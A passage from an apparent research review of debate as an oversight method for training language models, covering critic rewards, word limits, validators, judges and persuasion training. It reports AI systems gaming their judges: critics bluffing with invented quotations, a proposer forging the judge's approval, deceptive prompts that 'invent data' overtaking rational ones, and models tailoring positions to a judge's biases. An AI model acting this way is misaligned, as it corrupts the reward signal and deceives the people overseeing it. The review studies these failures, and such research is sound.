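When Kenton and colleagues trained critics with the answer key, the critics learned to recognise wrong solutions but were slow to learn how to convince the judge. The researchers froze the proposer in both experiments. In the second, the critic earned reward when the judge reached the correct verdict, so it had to defend correct solutions as well as refute wrong ones.

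That reward depends on the judge as well as on the critique. If the judge would reach the same verdict regardless of the critique, good and poor critiques get the same reward, high if the verdict is right and low if it is wrong. The critic can learn only from cases where its critique changes some votes, and even then random variation in the votes makes the effect hard to detect.

Long critiques swayed the same model in the early debate runs, so the judge can't have been hard to persuade in every case. Kenton and colleagues think persuading a judge of the truth is much harder to learn than exploiting its blind spots. If so, a critic rewarded only for rejections will tend to learn the exploits first, even when it could have found the real mistake.

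### Word limits

The best-tested remedy is to limit the length of critiques, as DeepMind did. Before the limits, critics wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The limits didn't apply to the critic's private reasoning, so the critic could still search at length for mistakes. Kenton and colleagues found similar proposer accuracy with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words.

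Critics under these limits mainly pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify, which often convinced the judge, or quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. The quibbles sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority.

In one debate, the proposer had to find every x for which three logarithmic expressions form a geometric sequence. It correctly answered 64 and 1/4, and separately ruled out x = 1, where the first term is zero. The critic called this separate check a contradiction and said the proposer had not shown that 64 and 1/4 were the only solutions. The judge rechecked the algebra, found that the quadratic equation had exactly two roots, and ruled for the proposer.

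A judge that can't redo the algebra is easier to mislead. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic began to bluff, inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the question. The judge was easily swayed. The critic's valid objections were almost all about copying errors. Even with the standard judge, critics allowed 150 words became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, though the proposer's accuracy held steady.

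A subtle error can take more than 150 words to explain, so under the limits a critic that has found one may be unable to make the judge understand it, and the proposer then earns reward for the mistake. Kenton and colleagues regard the limits as a stopgap, and expect critics to hack the judge unless something restrains them. A loose limit may not be enough, since the critics in the Qwen experiment still came to dominate when each turn was capped at 768 tokens, or more than 500 words.

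### Penalties for false objections

The Qwen team suggests penalizing the critic heavily whenever the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. Nobody has reported a test of this in debate training. Deciding which critiques are spurious is difficult. If the same judge decides, the proposer gains by calling every critique spurious, including the true ones. A judge that accepts false objections may also accept false denials.

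A related method, *RLAC* (2025), avoids this by having an external validator decide instead of the judge. The critic has to name one specific fault, such as a false statement in a biography or an input on which a program fails, and the validator checks it. If the fault is real, the critic gets 1 and the proposer 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed. The reward is still constant-sum, but the critic can't win it with harsh language or a false accusation.

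The researchers tested this on short biographies, with Wikipedia as the validator's reference. They measured the share of factual claims that were correct. For eight-sentence biographies by a model with 8 billion parameters, the results were:

| Training method | Share of claims correct | Checks by the validator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3% | – |
| Reward model that scores the whole text | 72.3% | – |
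| Checking every claim | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| Critic names one likely error | 88.9% | 76,800 |

The method also had the highest average scores on programming tasks, using 9% of the training data. Critics that kept learning worked better than fixed ones.

Checking a critic's claims requires a validator. An encyclopedia can settle a person's date of birth, and running a program can show whether it fails on a given input, but neither can settle whether a research plan is sound. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* identifies the open question as whether debate can break a vague judgement into objections and claims small enough for a judge to evaluate reliably. If it can, a model could validate each small claim, though it would make errors of its own.

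Rewarding the critic for conceding would also address this problem. Ethan Elasky, who co-wrote that paper, points out that the critic in the Qwen team's format has no reason to concede unless it earns something by doing so. But a critic guaranteed a reward for conceding might stop looking for mistakes, so the size of the reward would matter. Nobody has reported testing such a reward.

### Changing who speaks last

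If both players write their final statements at the same time, the critic can't save its attack until the proposer can no longer reply. The Qwen team proposed this but had not tested it. Elasky notes that it would stop one side from seeing more than the other, but that both could still hold back their best arguments until the end.

Elasky's comment appears under *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a 2026 post by a former competitive debater. The post recommends two rules from American policy debate, a school and college format. Debaters may not introduce new arguments in their final speeches, and the side defending the proposal speaks last. Elasky suggests a version for models in which every argument must appear in a player's first speech or respond directly to something new. Under this rule, a critic that first agreed with the solution could not later attack a step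 it had already had the chance to dispute.

The judge would have to enforce such a rule, and a judge that gives way to emphatic language may not notice when a critic breaks it. Another option, which Elasky takes from Barnes and Christiano, lets either player give up some of its reward for an extra round, which the proposer could use to answer a last-minute attack. All of these remain proposals. Elasky warns that competitive debate formats for people have degenerated under pressure to win, and thinks they are more useful as a guide to how debate fails.

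None of these changes would stop the critic from reading the solution before choosing its attack.

### Stronger judges

Stronger judges have made it harder for critics to win without being right, but have not prevented it. The Qwen judge took longer than the Llama judge to start rejecting more correct answers, but it eventually did. DeepMind's standard judge rejected bluffs that the weakened judge accepted, but it still needed the word limits.

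The drawback of using a judge as strong as the debaters depends on what debate is for. If the aim is to learn how people could supervise systems far more capable than themselves, such a judge removes the difficulty under study. The Qwen team has nevertheless come to think that AI companies may want their best models as judges. It argues that developers could then rely on debate only for tasks where people can judge the small claims a debate ends on, and can train the judge to do this at least as well as they do.

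Developers can also keep training the judge, as Anthropic did in 2023, so it learns to resist new tricks. But Anthropic trained its judge on correct answers, which developers don't have for the tasks debate is meant for.

### Draws and critics that don't learn

A judge that can declare a draw doesn't have to pick a winner when it can't tell who is right, but Kenton and colleagues saw no benefit from this and don't explain why. If a draw splits the reward, one possible reason is that a critic facing a correct solution can earn half the reward without winning, just by creating enough doubt. The Qwen and Llama judges also had three verdicts to choose from, and the team wonders whether redefining the verdicts would reduce the hacking.

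The simplest way to keep a critic from learning tricks is not to train it. Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiments offer some support for this approach, since selecting the most effective critiques did not clearly change the proposer's accuracy compared with using an ordinary prompted critic. But DeepMind's frozen critics brought no gain over RLAIF.

An untrained critic can also fail by objecting too quickly. To save money, Arcadia Alignment turned off the debaters' private reasoning, so the critic had to look for mistakes in full view of the judge. It often announced several flaws and withdrew each one before reaching a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust it.

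## What the opponent, the rebuttal and the judge each contribute

If debate training makes the proposer more accurate, the cause could be the presence of a critic, the critic's own training, the chance to reply, or the choice of judge. A full training run for every combination takes too much compute, so researchers have mostly varied these parts one at a time, using models with fixed weights.

### Stronger debaters in 2024

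In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues ran debates about the QuALITY stories, which the judges could not read, and assigned each debater an answer to defend. They made 20 debaters of different strength from four language models, using best-of-N sampling and a method in which a second model criticises a draft and the debater revises it. With strong debaters, a model judge was right 76% of the time and human judges 88%. Model and human judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 48% and 60% of the time.

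Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage grew with their skill, so better debaters led to more accurate verdicts. When human judges chose the wrong answer, it was most often because the honest debater argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations. The comparison with consultancy is less informative because, as Michael points out, the model judge believed the lone consultant about 90% of the time, so almost any second speaker would have helped it.

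*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* extended the comparison to nine tasks. Stronger debaters again improved verdicts when the judge could not see the source article. When the judge could see everything, as in mathematics and logic questions, debaters differed less in persuasiveness and the judge's accuracy hardly changed. Picking the most persuasive of four speeches seemed to make debaters more persuasive without making verdicts more accurate, which the paper presents as a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method.

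On these fully visible questions, debate was also little or no better than letting the judge answer alone when the judge was somewhat weaker than the debaters. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did better alone, probably because it was too weak to follow the arguments. A judge that was the same model as the debaters also did better alone, and in that case the debaters were no more capable than the judge.

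### Best-of-N on a tree of debates

Arcadia Alignment designed its method to measure the proposer's answers, whereas both 2024 papers measured the judge. For each question, it samples 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, when there is a third turn, 20 rebuttals to each critique. With the third turn, this takes about 52,500 calls to the debating model, or roughly $500 per question with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judge reads each debate and answers only "yes" or "no", without reasoning, when asked whether the solution is correct. The proposer's score is the judge's probability for "yes" divided by the sum of its probabilities for "yes" and "no".

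The sampled debates form a tree, with solutions as the main branches and critiques as smaller ones. To imitate training, the researchers shift probability towards the branches that suit each player. They use best-of-n, with repeats allowed among the n items drawn. Nobody has to do the drawing, because the chance of selecting an item follows from its rank. If the pool has N items and r is an item's rank counted up from the worst, that chance is:

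(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that no drawn item is better than this one, and the second is the chance that every drawn item is worse. All items are equally likely when n is 1, and the best item's probability approaches 1 as n grows.

The calculation starts at the end of the debate and works backwards. The following example uses invented scores, three solutions with three critiques each, and n = 2 for both players. The formula gives the best of three items a 5/9 probability of being selected, the middle one 3/9 and the worst 1/9.

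| Solution | Score with no critic | Scores after each critique | Value with an ordinary critic | Value with a best-of-2 critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.60 | 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| B (wrong) | 0.85 | 0.80, 0.70, 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| C (wrong) | 0.70 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

An ordinary critic picks critiques at random, so a solution's value is the plain average of its three scores. A best-of-2 critic favors critiques that lead to lower scores. With this critic, B's value is 5/9 × 0.15 + 3/9 × 0.70 + 1/9 × 0.80, or about 0.41. The proposer then applies best-of-2 to the solutions, using these values.

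A proposer that picks at random is right one time in three. If it selects by the judge's score with no critic, A ranks last and accuracy drops to 1/9, or 11%. With an ordinary critic, A ranks first and accuracy rises to 5/9, or 56%. The best-of-2 critic triples A's lead over B, from 0.05 to 0.15, but accuracy stays at 56% because the ranking doesn't change.

A stronger critic makes a difference when the damaging critique is rare. Suppose the first two critiques of B had left its score at 0.85. B's average would then be 0.62, and it would beat A despite the third critique. The best-of-2 critic gives that third critique more weight, which lowers B's average to 0.46 and puts A back in first place.

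### Adding a critic and improving it

Arcadia Alignment ran this procedure on 28 questions that Sonnet got right in at most 60% of attempts. The questions were programming problems from LiveCodeBench, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems from miniF2F-Lean, which the model must prove in the formal language Lean. The main judge was Qwen3.6-35B.

With no critic, selecting by the judge's score raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 percentage points but lowered it on the programming problems. Adding a critic removed that decline, and on the Lean theorems it lowered win rates and raised accuracy. To check whether longer transcripts explained the gains, the team let a lone proposer think for as many extra tokens as the longest debate used. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but on Lean the extra thinking helped more than debate did.

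Replacing the ordinary critic with a best-of-10 critic barely changed the proposer's average accuracy. This held for several debaters and judges, and a second set of 30 questions chosen at random gave similar results.

Results differed between questions, which the average doesn't show. The stronger critic did help on five of the ten programming problems, because its critiques were more likely to include a counterexample, an input on which the program gives the wrong output. One problem was to find how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a tree with N arms of length M. The proposer had guessed a formula that fitted the one worked example in the question. In an ordinary critique, the critic tried some small cases and concluded that the formula kept matching by accident, and the judge's score was 0.59. In a stronger critique, the critic tried two arms of length one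 and said that the answer should be 4, where the formula gives 6, and the score fell to zero.

Arcadia Alignment counts this as a successful counterexample. The formula does fail on that input, but the critic's arithmetic was wrong (the correct value is 5), and a judge limited to one word had no space to check it. The same critique might have convinced the judge just as easily against a correct solution. On another problem, even the strongest critic could not find a counterexample, and optimising the critic made the proposer less accurate.

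Extra critiques can make a solution's average score more reliable, or they can supply one unusually strong attack. A follow-up comment on the post reports that the first effect was large and the second was minimal except on programming problems with a rebuttal. The "ordinary critic" in the main result is an average over 50 critiques of each solution, so a training run that samples one critique per solution gets a much noisier ranking from the same critic.

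### Whether the critic has to learn

Kenton and colleagues take the opposite view, calling it essential to train the critic alongside the proposer, because their frozen critics brought no improvement over RLAIF. They give no figures for those runs and don't report how capable the frozen critics were compared with the trained one.

The amount of optimisation may explain much of the disagreement. Best-of-20 can only choose among answers the model already gives fairly often, but a long training run can produce answers the original model would almost never write, such as the solutions with invented remarks from the judge. A frozen critic can't adapt to new tricks, however common they become. Arcadia Alignment suggests that optimising the critic may help only after the proposer has begun to exploit the unoptimised one, and some of its accuracy curves were already starting to bend downwards.

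During training, a proposer can also find a weakness in the frozen critic on one problem and exploit it on all the others. Best-of-N sampling cannot reveal this.

The number of questions also limits what can be concluded from the null result. As optimisation increases, the estimates depend more on a few extreme critiques, so they get noisier where an effect should be largest. Arcadia Alignment says it can't tell from its data whether optimising the critic is useful, unnecessary or harmful.

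The ranking rule may also hide a benefit. In the worked example, tripling A's lead over B changed nothing, because best-of-N uses only the order of the candidates. In reinforcement learning with a few noisy votes, a wider lead would make the update more likely to favour A.

The difference in judges seems less important. DeepMind's judge reasoned at length, while Arcadia Alignment's answered in one word. But when Arcadia Alignment let its judge reason about the programming problems, the conclusions about the critic hardly changed.

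In the main runs of DeepMind's comparison, the critic and the proposer share weights, so practice at finding mistakes might also make the model better at avoiding them. Using a separate, frozen model as the critic removes both that practice and the critic's ability to adapt, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The trained critic also stopped improving about a quarter of the way through training, while the proposer's accuracy held up long afterwards. A critic that trains briefly and then stays fixed might therefore be enough, but nobody has reported trying this.

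The two findings can both be right, because a prompted critic may rank a model's current answers well and still fail against a proposer that has trained against it for a long time. For long runs, DeepMind's result deserves more weight because it comes from actual training, although one sentence about preliminary experiments is weak support for the word "essential". Critics that kept learning also did better in the experiments with factual biographies and programs, where an external validator checked the critic's claims.

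### When a critic improves the judge's verdicts

A critic can help only a judge that uses its criticism. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge on programming problems and grid puzzles. The judge could read the whole problem and the proposed solution. The paper compared debate with a consultant that chose and defended its own answer, so the baseline was not weakened by having to argue for something false.

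The measure is macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 scores for correct and wrong solutions. Each F1 score combines the share of a class that the judge finds with how often it is right when it names that class. A judge that approves everything gets a low macro-F1 even when most solutions are correct. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, its accuracy is 60.8% but its macro-F1 is only 0.378.

The researchers also reviewed transcripts and recorded how often the judge worked something out for itself instead of summarising what the debaters said. The last two columns below give these rates for correct verdicts.

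| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate (macro-F1 points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
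| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The first gain depends partly on the prompt and shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler one.

Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge did less checking of its own once the critic had spoken. In all five pairings, the debating model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, but this more obvious advantage didn't make debate helpful when the judge could check equally well. The critic was better than the judge only in the pairings where the judge kept up its own checking, and five pairings are too few to show whether either condition would be enough alone.

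Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post they rewrote in June 2026, added mathematics and reported gains in five of eight combinations of task and models. For the strongest Qwen pairing, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of this drop would occur anyway, because a critic tends to be wrong on harder questions. Elasky and colleagues nevertheless conclude that much of the time the judge was probably accepting the critic's conclusion without properly checking it. This weakens the earlier account of judges that treat a critique as a claim to verify. A judge can appear to check a critique and still accept its conclusion regardless, and the checking rates in the table cover only correct verdicts.

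Some of the gains in mathematics shrink when debate is compared with ordinary RLAIF, in which the judge reads a solution without further speeches in its favour. For the gpt-oss pairing, macro-F1 was 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with full consultancy, but 0.750 when the judge saw only the solution, so the critic only undid the harm of the consultant's extra speeches. The puzzle results hold up much better against this baseline. With Gemini, debate scored 0.906 and the solution alone scored 0.719.

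The larger difficulty for training is that the critic in these experiments could agree with the proposer. A commenter who had worked on adversarial debate said the set-up "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", and the researchers agreed that it is not adversarial. When a critic is free to agree, its decision to object is useful evidence, and a judge that follows the critic will do fairly well. A critic trained on the reward 1 − r ends up objecting to nearly everything, so the judge learns nothing from the fact that it objected. The judge then has to assess the content of the objection, and these judges may have lacked that skill.

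### The same researchers' earlier failures

Four months before the June update, Elasky and Nakasako had reported mostly negative results. Their debaters were GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, with the smaller GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-4B as judges. Judges were less accurate with debate than with consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, about as accurate in four, and more accurate in one. In nearly every condition, judges who saw only the proposed solutions, without any speeches, did at least as well as judges who saw a debate.

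The worst failures came from a format in which two debaters each proposed a solution and the judge could accept both, one or neither. On programming problems where both GPT-5-mini solutions were wrong, the judge's verdicts were 62% accurate after consultancy and 11% after debate. The researchers think the judge saw two confident debaters answering each other's objections and assumed one of them had to be right. They later dropped this format because debaters whose reward depends only on their own answers have no reason to engage with each other.

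The later study succeeded where the first had failed, but it differed in several ways at once, with one proposer, more capable judges, harder problems and cleaner labels. In the original version of the earlier programming benchmark, 171 of 1,140 tasks had broken tests and 208 had ambiguous instructions. The researchers repaired the benchmark for the first study but abandoned it afterwards because they still did not trust the answers.

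In the earlier study, better arguments sometimes made the judge more accurate. The researchers held the solutions fixed, generated four versions of each speech and kept the one that scored highest. On puzzles with a single GPT-5-mini proposer, this raised the judge's accuracy in debate from 72.6% to 80.1%, but accuracy in consultancy fell from 78.0% to 75.0%. On programming problems with a single proposer, the same selection helped consultancy slightly more than debate. These results are consistent with Arcadia Alignment's null result, because a judge can become more accurate without changing which of the proposer's solutions ranks highest.

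### When a rebuttal has something to do

Most tests without training found no benefit from further turns. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, cutting debates from three turns to one had no significant effect. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94–99% of cases for the three pairings that benefited from debate.

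In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, a rebuttal made the proposer more accurate on the programming problems and the puzzles, but less accurate on the Lean theorems, although its win rate there went up. Choosing the most persuasive of many rebuttals made essentially no difference compared with using an ordinary one.

Much of this difference may come from whether the critic was allowed to agree. Critics that could agree with a solution erred mainly by approving wrong ones, so they raised few false objections for a rebuttal to answer. Arcadia Alignment's prompts forbade the critic to concede, so it attacked every correct solution and gave the proposer false objections to correct. This explanation also fits DeepMind's finding that a rebuttal helped only the weakened judge, which could not dismiss the critic's bluffs on its own. If this explanation is right, rebuttals should matter more in adversarial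 training than they did in tests where the critic could agree.

A reply is useful only if the judge can tell a good one from a bad one. A Lean proof is correct if the software accepts it, and one misnamed lemma makes it fail. A proposer can reply that the lemma exists and that the critic misremembers the library, and a judge that cannot run the software has little basis for deciding who is right. Arcadia Alignment does not explain the harm on these theorems, but a rising win rate with falling accuracy is what one would expect if the rebuttals were persuading the judge of claims it could not check.

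### People and models as judges

The University of Buenos Aires study by Carro and colleagues changed the judge but kept the debaters the same. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued assigned sides for three turns each, with at most 100 words per turn. One debate was about whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s had supported exploratory research or restricted an existing market. Someone who believes supersonic airliners never existed will lean towards the first answer, which is false.

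The rise in human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but it looks more impressive than it is because accuracy started below chance. People who answered at random after the debate would have risen to 50%. The group that heard a single consultant began at 51.3% and finished at 48.8%, so the two groups ended about 9 points apart.

People were more accurate when they were more confident. In the pooled results from two of the experiments, people who had just read a debate were right 61.3% of the time. Keeping only judgements made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised accuracy to 75.0%, but discarded almost three quarters of them. Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight for the confident ones, gave an accuracy of 65.3%. Letting people discuss the case after the debate did not improve accuracy. A developer could use filtering or voting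 to get a cleaner reward from human judges, but would need many more judgements for each training example.

The model judges are harder to compare with people because they started with more knowledge. The commercial models' accuracy before the debate ranged from about 84% to 93%, which left little room for improvement, and only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the judge is weaker than the debaters but still able to evaluate their arguments, as the 2024 results on visible questions also indicated. They call this tentative because they did not vary the gap in ability directly. Debate did help the human judges, for whom this gap was presumably largest.

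A judge can give an accurate reward without becoming more accurate during the debate. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy dropped to 79.0%, but at that level the true side still wins 58 percentage points more often than the false side, compared with 15 points for the human judges. The model would have given the stronger training signal in favour of the truth on these questions, with or without debate, because it could already answer most of them correctly. This advantage does not extend to questions beyond the judge's knowledge, which are the ones debate is meant for.

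To imitate such questions, the researchers told model judges to start from a true or a false belief about the subject. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, debate strengthened whatever it already believed. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% for judges with true beliefs and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% for those with false beliefs. Debate helped Gemini 2.5 Pro judges with false beliefs, raising their accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%, but about four out of five still chose the false answer. A model trained with either judge would get more reward by defending the judge's mistake than by correcting it.

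The judge's false beliefs came from a prompt with instructions to answer from an assigned perspective but to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough. The judge may therefore have been stubborn partly because it was following the first instruction. A belief that a model acquired in training could be easier or harder to shift.

Panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were no more accurate than panels of three, and when the copies discussed a case, those in the minority tended to give in whether or not they were right. In panels of three, minority judges who started with the true belief abandoned the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while those who started with the false belief adopted the correct answer 17.7% of the time. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed different models and personas. DeepMind's eight votes from one model reduce random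 noise, but all eight would reflect any false belief the model held. Votes from different models might not, though nobody has reported debate training with a mixed panel.

Carro and colleagues conclude that developers should not assume debate's benefits extend to fully automated training. In DeepMind's study, a model judge stayed reliable on mathematics it could partly work out for itself. Carro and colleagues' study doesn't contradict that result, because its debaters had no debate training and argued assigned sides, but it suggests that the judge's reliability may depend on the subject. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* recommends that, before relying on debate, developers test whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge does on the intended task. One test would not be enough in a training run, because the critic keeps changing and even a frozen judge can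 become less careful as the texts it reads change.

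## Training for persuasion outside oversight research

Researchers also train models to argue well for purposes unrelated to supervising stronger AI. Some want a chatbot that will write in support of whichever side its user takes, while others want to sell products or win tournaments. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that can win full policy debates, using a large archive of debate evidence. This work shows how pressure to persuade affects a model when the contest isn't designed to favour the truth.

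### Debates as a source of training texts

*Can LLMs Speak For Diverse People?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces DebateTune, a method that trains a model to keep to the side its user has chosen. In the paper's motivating example, a user with religious objections asked Vicuna 7B, an open model, for a case against mandatory organ donation, and the model argued for donation instead.

The training texts come from debates between two ChatGPT agents. One agent writes a statement supporting a given argument, such as that AI regulation should put human well-being first. The other looks for logical flaws, asks questions and argues the opposing case. The first agent answers and revises its statement. After two rounds, it writes a final statement that takes the whole exchange into account. The researchers produced such statements for three arguments on each side of 630 controversial topics.

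Only the final statements go into the training set. For each topic t, side d and argument a, the model learns by supervised fine-tuning to make the final statement s more likely:

maximise Σ log pθ(s | t, d, a)

DebateTune uses the final statements for both sides of a debate as training examples, however the exchange went, and no judge reads the debates. The opponent only supplies objections that the writer can answer in advance. *ACC-Collab* (Estornell, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a paper on cooperative teams that uses DebateTune as a baseline, describes it as training models to win debates against other models, although the method does not reward winning.

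The main measure was how reliably the model kept to its side. GPT-4 was given each response, but not the side the prompt had requested, and estimated how much of the text supported the proposition and how much opposed it. On 80 new topics, DebateTune kept to the requested side 96.9% of the time, compared with 84.8% for Vicuna 7B. Llama 2 Chat 7B did so only 31.3% of the time, because it tended to refuse or take a middle position.

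The debates themselves improved the score. A model trained on statements that ChatGPT had written about the same topics without debating scored 87.9%. One round of debate raised the score to 95.2% and a second to 96.9%, while a third round added nothing. Most of the improvement came on arguments against the proposition, where the score rose from 81.3% without debate to 97.9% with two rounds. The effect on general quality was smaller. GPT-4 preferred the no-debate model's response to Vicuna's in 118 of 160 comparisons, and the two-round model's in 135.

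These results do not show that the statements persuade anyone. A model with a perfect score for keeping to its side would defend a false claim as readily as a true one. That is useful in a debater that is assigned a side, but it is not evidence that rewarding a model for winning improves accuracy.

### Evolving prompts for persuasion or for truth

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, rewarded winning, but they optimised prompts rather than the model's weights. They suspected that optimising for correct answers leads to memorisation, and that having to convince a judge teaches skills that carry over to new questions.

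Their method, DebateQD, starts with 35 short prompts in seven families. The rationality family includes "You use logical deduction to win debates", and the deception family includes "You invent data". One family contains deliberately bad tactics as a check on the method. Qwen 2.5 models act as debaters and judge, and also write the new prompts. The debates are about QuALITY stories that the judge cannot read, and each debater has an assigned answer. Each generation has four steps:

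1. The prompts play a tournament in which each meets opponents of similar rank. Every match consists of four debates, so that both prompts argue both answers and speak both first and second.
2. A program calculates an Elo rating for each prompt from the judge's probabilities.
3. The lower-rated half of each family drops out. In the family of bad tactics, the higher-rated half drops out instead.
4. The model writes replacements in the style of the survivors.

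After 20 generations, the researchers test the 15 highest-rated prompts on new questions.

In the version that optimises for truth, each pair of prompts has a rating. A pair succeeds when the judge picks the correct answer, whichever debater was defending it, so the debater with the false answer can help its pair by arguing badly. The pair's expected chance of success is 1/(1 + 10^((Q − T)/400)), where T is the pair's rating and Q is the question's difficulty rating.

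Reedi and colleagues changed both the objective and the instructions for writing new prompts, which asked for persuasive prompts in one version and truth-seeking pairs in the other. The comparison is therefore not quite as clean as they suggest when they say that they changed only the objective.

Their main measure is the generalisation gap, which is accuracy on training questions minus accuracy on test questions. The table gives it in percentage points, with the persuasion result before the truth result.

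| Questions in each set | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.3 / 11.7 | 1.5 / 3.3 | −7.1 / 2.6 |
| 5 | −2.8 / 4.7 | −1.9 / 0.0 | −2.3 / −6.0 |
| 10 | −1.1 / 4.8 | 0.0 / 2.5 | −0.7 / 2.3 |
| 100 | −0.4 / 0.2 | −0.3 / −1.9 | −0.4 / 2.8 |

The gap between training and test performance was lower for persuasion in ten of the twelve conditions. The largest difference, 13.9 points, comes from an experiment with three training questions and three test questions. Where the gap is negative, the prompts did better on the test questions, probably because those questions were easier. With 100 questions in each set, the gap for persuasion was lower by 0.6 and 3.2 points for two of the models and higher by 1.6 points for the third.

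This measure has a more basic problem. The persuasion version never uses the correct answers, so it cannot overfit to them, and its gap would be small even if the prompts had not improved at all. Accuracy on new questions is a better test. Reedi and colleagues report that the persuasion version often matched or beat the truth version there, despite lower accuracy in training.

Kenton and colleagues also found that learning to convince a judge carries over easily to new problems, but they took this as a warning because tricks carry over too. Some of the DebateQD results support each view. In one run with the smallest model, prompts with higher Elo ratings led to more accurate verdicts on new questions (r = 0.89), though including the deliberately bad prompts probably strengthens that correlation. In another run with the same model, rational prompts led for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive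 ones overtook them in the last two. In one example, the final deceptive prompts told the debater to pose as the leading authority and stress an overwhelming consensus. Reedi and colleagues conclude that persuasion should not be the only objective.

An experiment that evolves prompts gives weaker evidence about training than one that changes weights. A prompt can only bring out behaviour the model is already capable of, and the model reasons no better afterwards without the prompt. A prompt of a few hundred words also has little room to store answers, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much a model would memorise if its weights could change. Twenty generations of short instructions cannot search as widely as a long reinforcement learning run. In one such run, DeepMind's unopposed proposer learned to forge the judge's approval in nearly every solution. Reedi and colleagues leave reinforcement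 learning to future work.

### Arguing with or against a belief

Assigned-side debate treats the debater as equally willing to defend either answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested whether the model's own preference matters. They put 300 moral and opinion questions to o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. One was whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. The researchers counted a model's most frequent answer over five attempts as its belief, and dropped every question on which rewording changed any model's answer, leaving 145.

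The models, which had no debate training, then debated these questions in front of Claude 3.5 Haiku, each arguing both for and against its own belief. All four were more persuasive when defending what they believed, both in debates and when arguing alone as consultants.

But GPT-5-chat tended to rate the arguments that models made against their own beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported. The researchers gave it pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, without telling it which one matched the model's belief. Carro and colleagues point out that lying takes people more effort and often leads to longer, more elaborate stories, but they do not know whether anything similar happens in language models.

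The judge's own opinions could explain much of this. Across repeated simultaneous debates on the same question, Haiku chose the same side 84.5% of the time on average, even though the debaters changed. Most models would also give the same answer to many of the questions, such as whether to joke about a stranger's height to make friends laugh. If Haiku already agreed with the debater's belief, the debater could win with a weaker argument. Agreement would matter less to GPT-5-chat, which rated the text rather than deciding who was right. The researchers did not measure Haiku's beliefs beforehand, so they cannot separate this effect from a real advantage of sincerity.

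If sincerity does help, the debater assigned the correct answer has an edge whenever the model's belief is true. But training could erode that edge, because the model practises arguing against its beliefs as much as for them. Carro and colleagues cite research showing that people find lying easier with practice. The quality ratings also suggest that the reward should depend on which answer the judge thinks is correct, because a reward for the better-written argument might favour the debater who doesn't believe its own case.

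Letting models choose their side would not guarantee sincerity either. When the researchers described a judge whose character conflicted with the models' beliefs, the models often chose to defend the position that suited the judge. Without such a description, they rarely abandoned their own position. A proposer with information about its judge's prejudices might likewise choose answers to suit them.

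Speaking order also affects the judge's decision. When the second debater could read the first one's argument before replying, the judge significantly favoured the second debater in five of six pairings. An experiment that assigns sides therefore has to balance speaking order too.

Since the questions had no correct answers, the study cannot show whether any of this makes verdicts more accurate.

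### Competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to win over customers, voters and social media users. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages from the same source text, with instructions to be persuasive but stay faithful to it. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people, who each read both messages and chose one. Each person had a short biography, and some were film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

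The simpler training method, rejection fine-tuning, discards the losing message and trains the model to imitate the one that most of the audience chose, along with the reasoning that led to it. The second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each audience member thought of the two messages.

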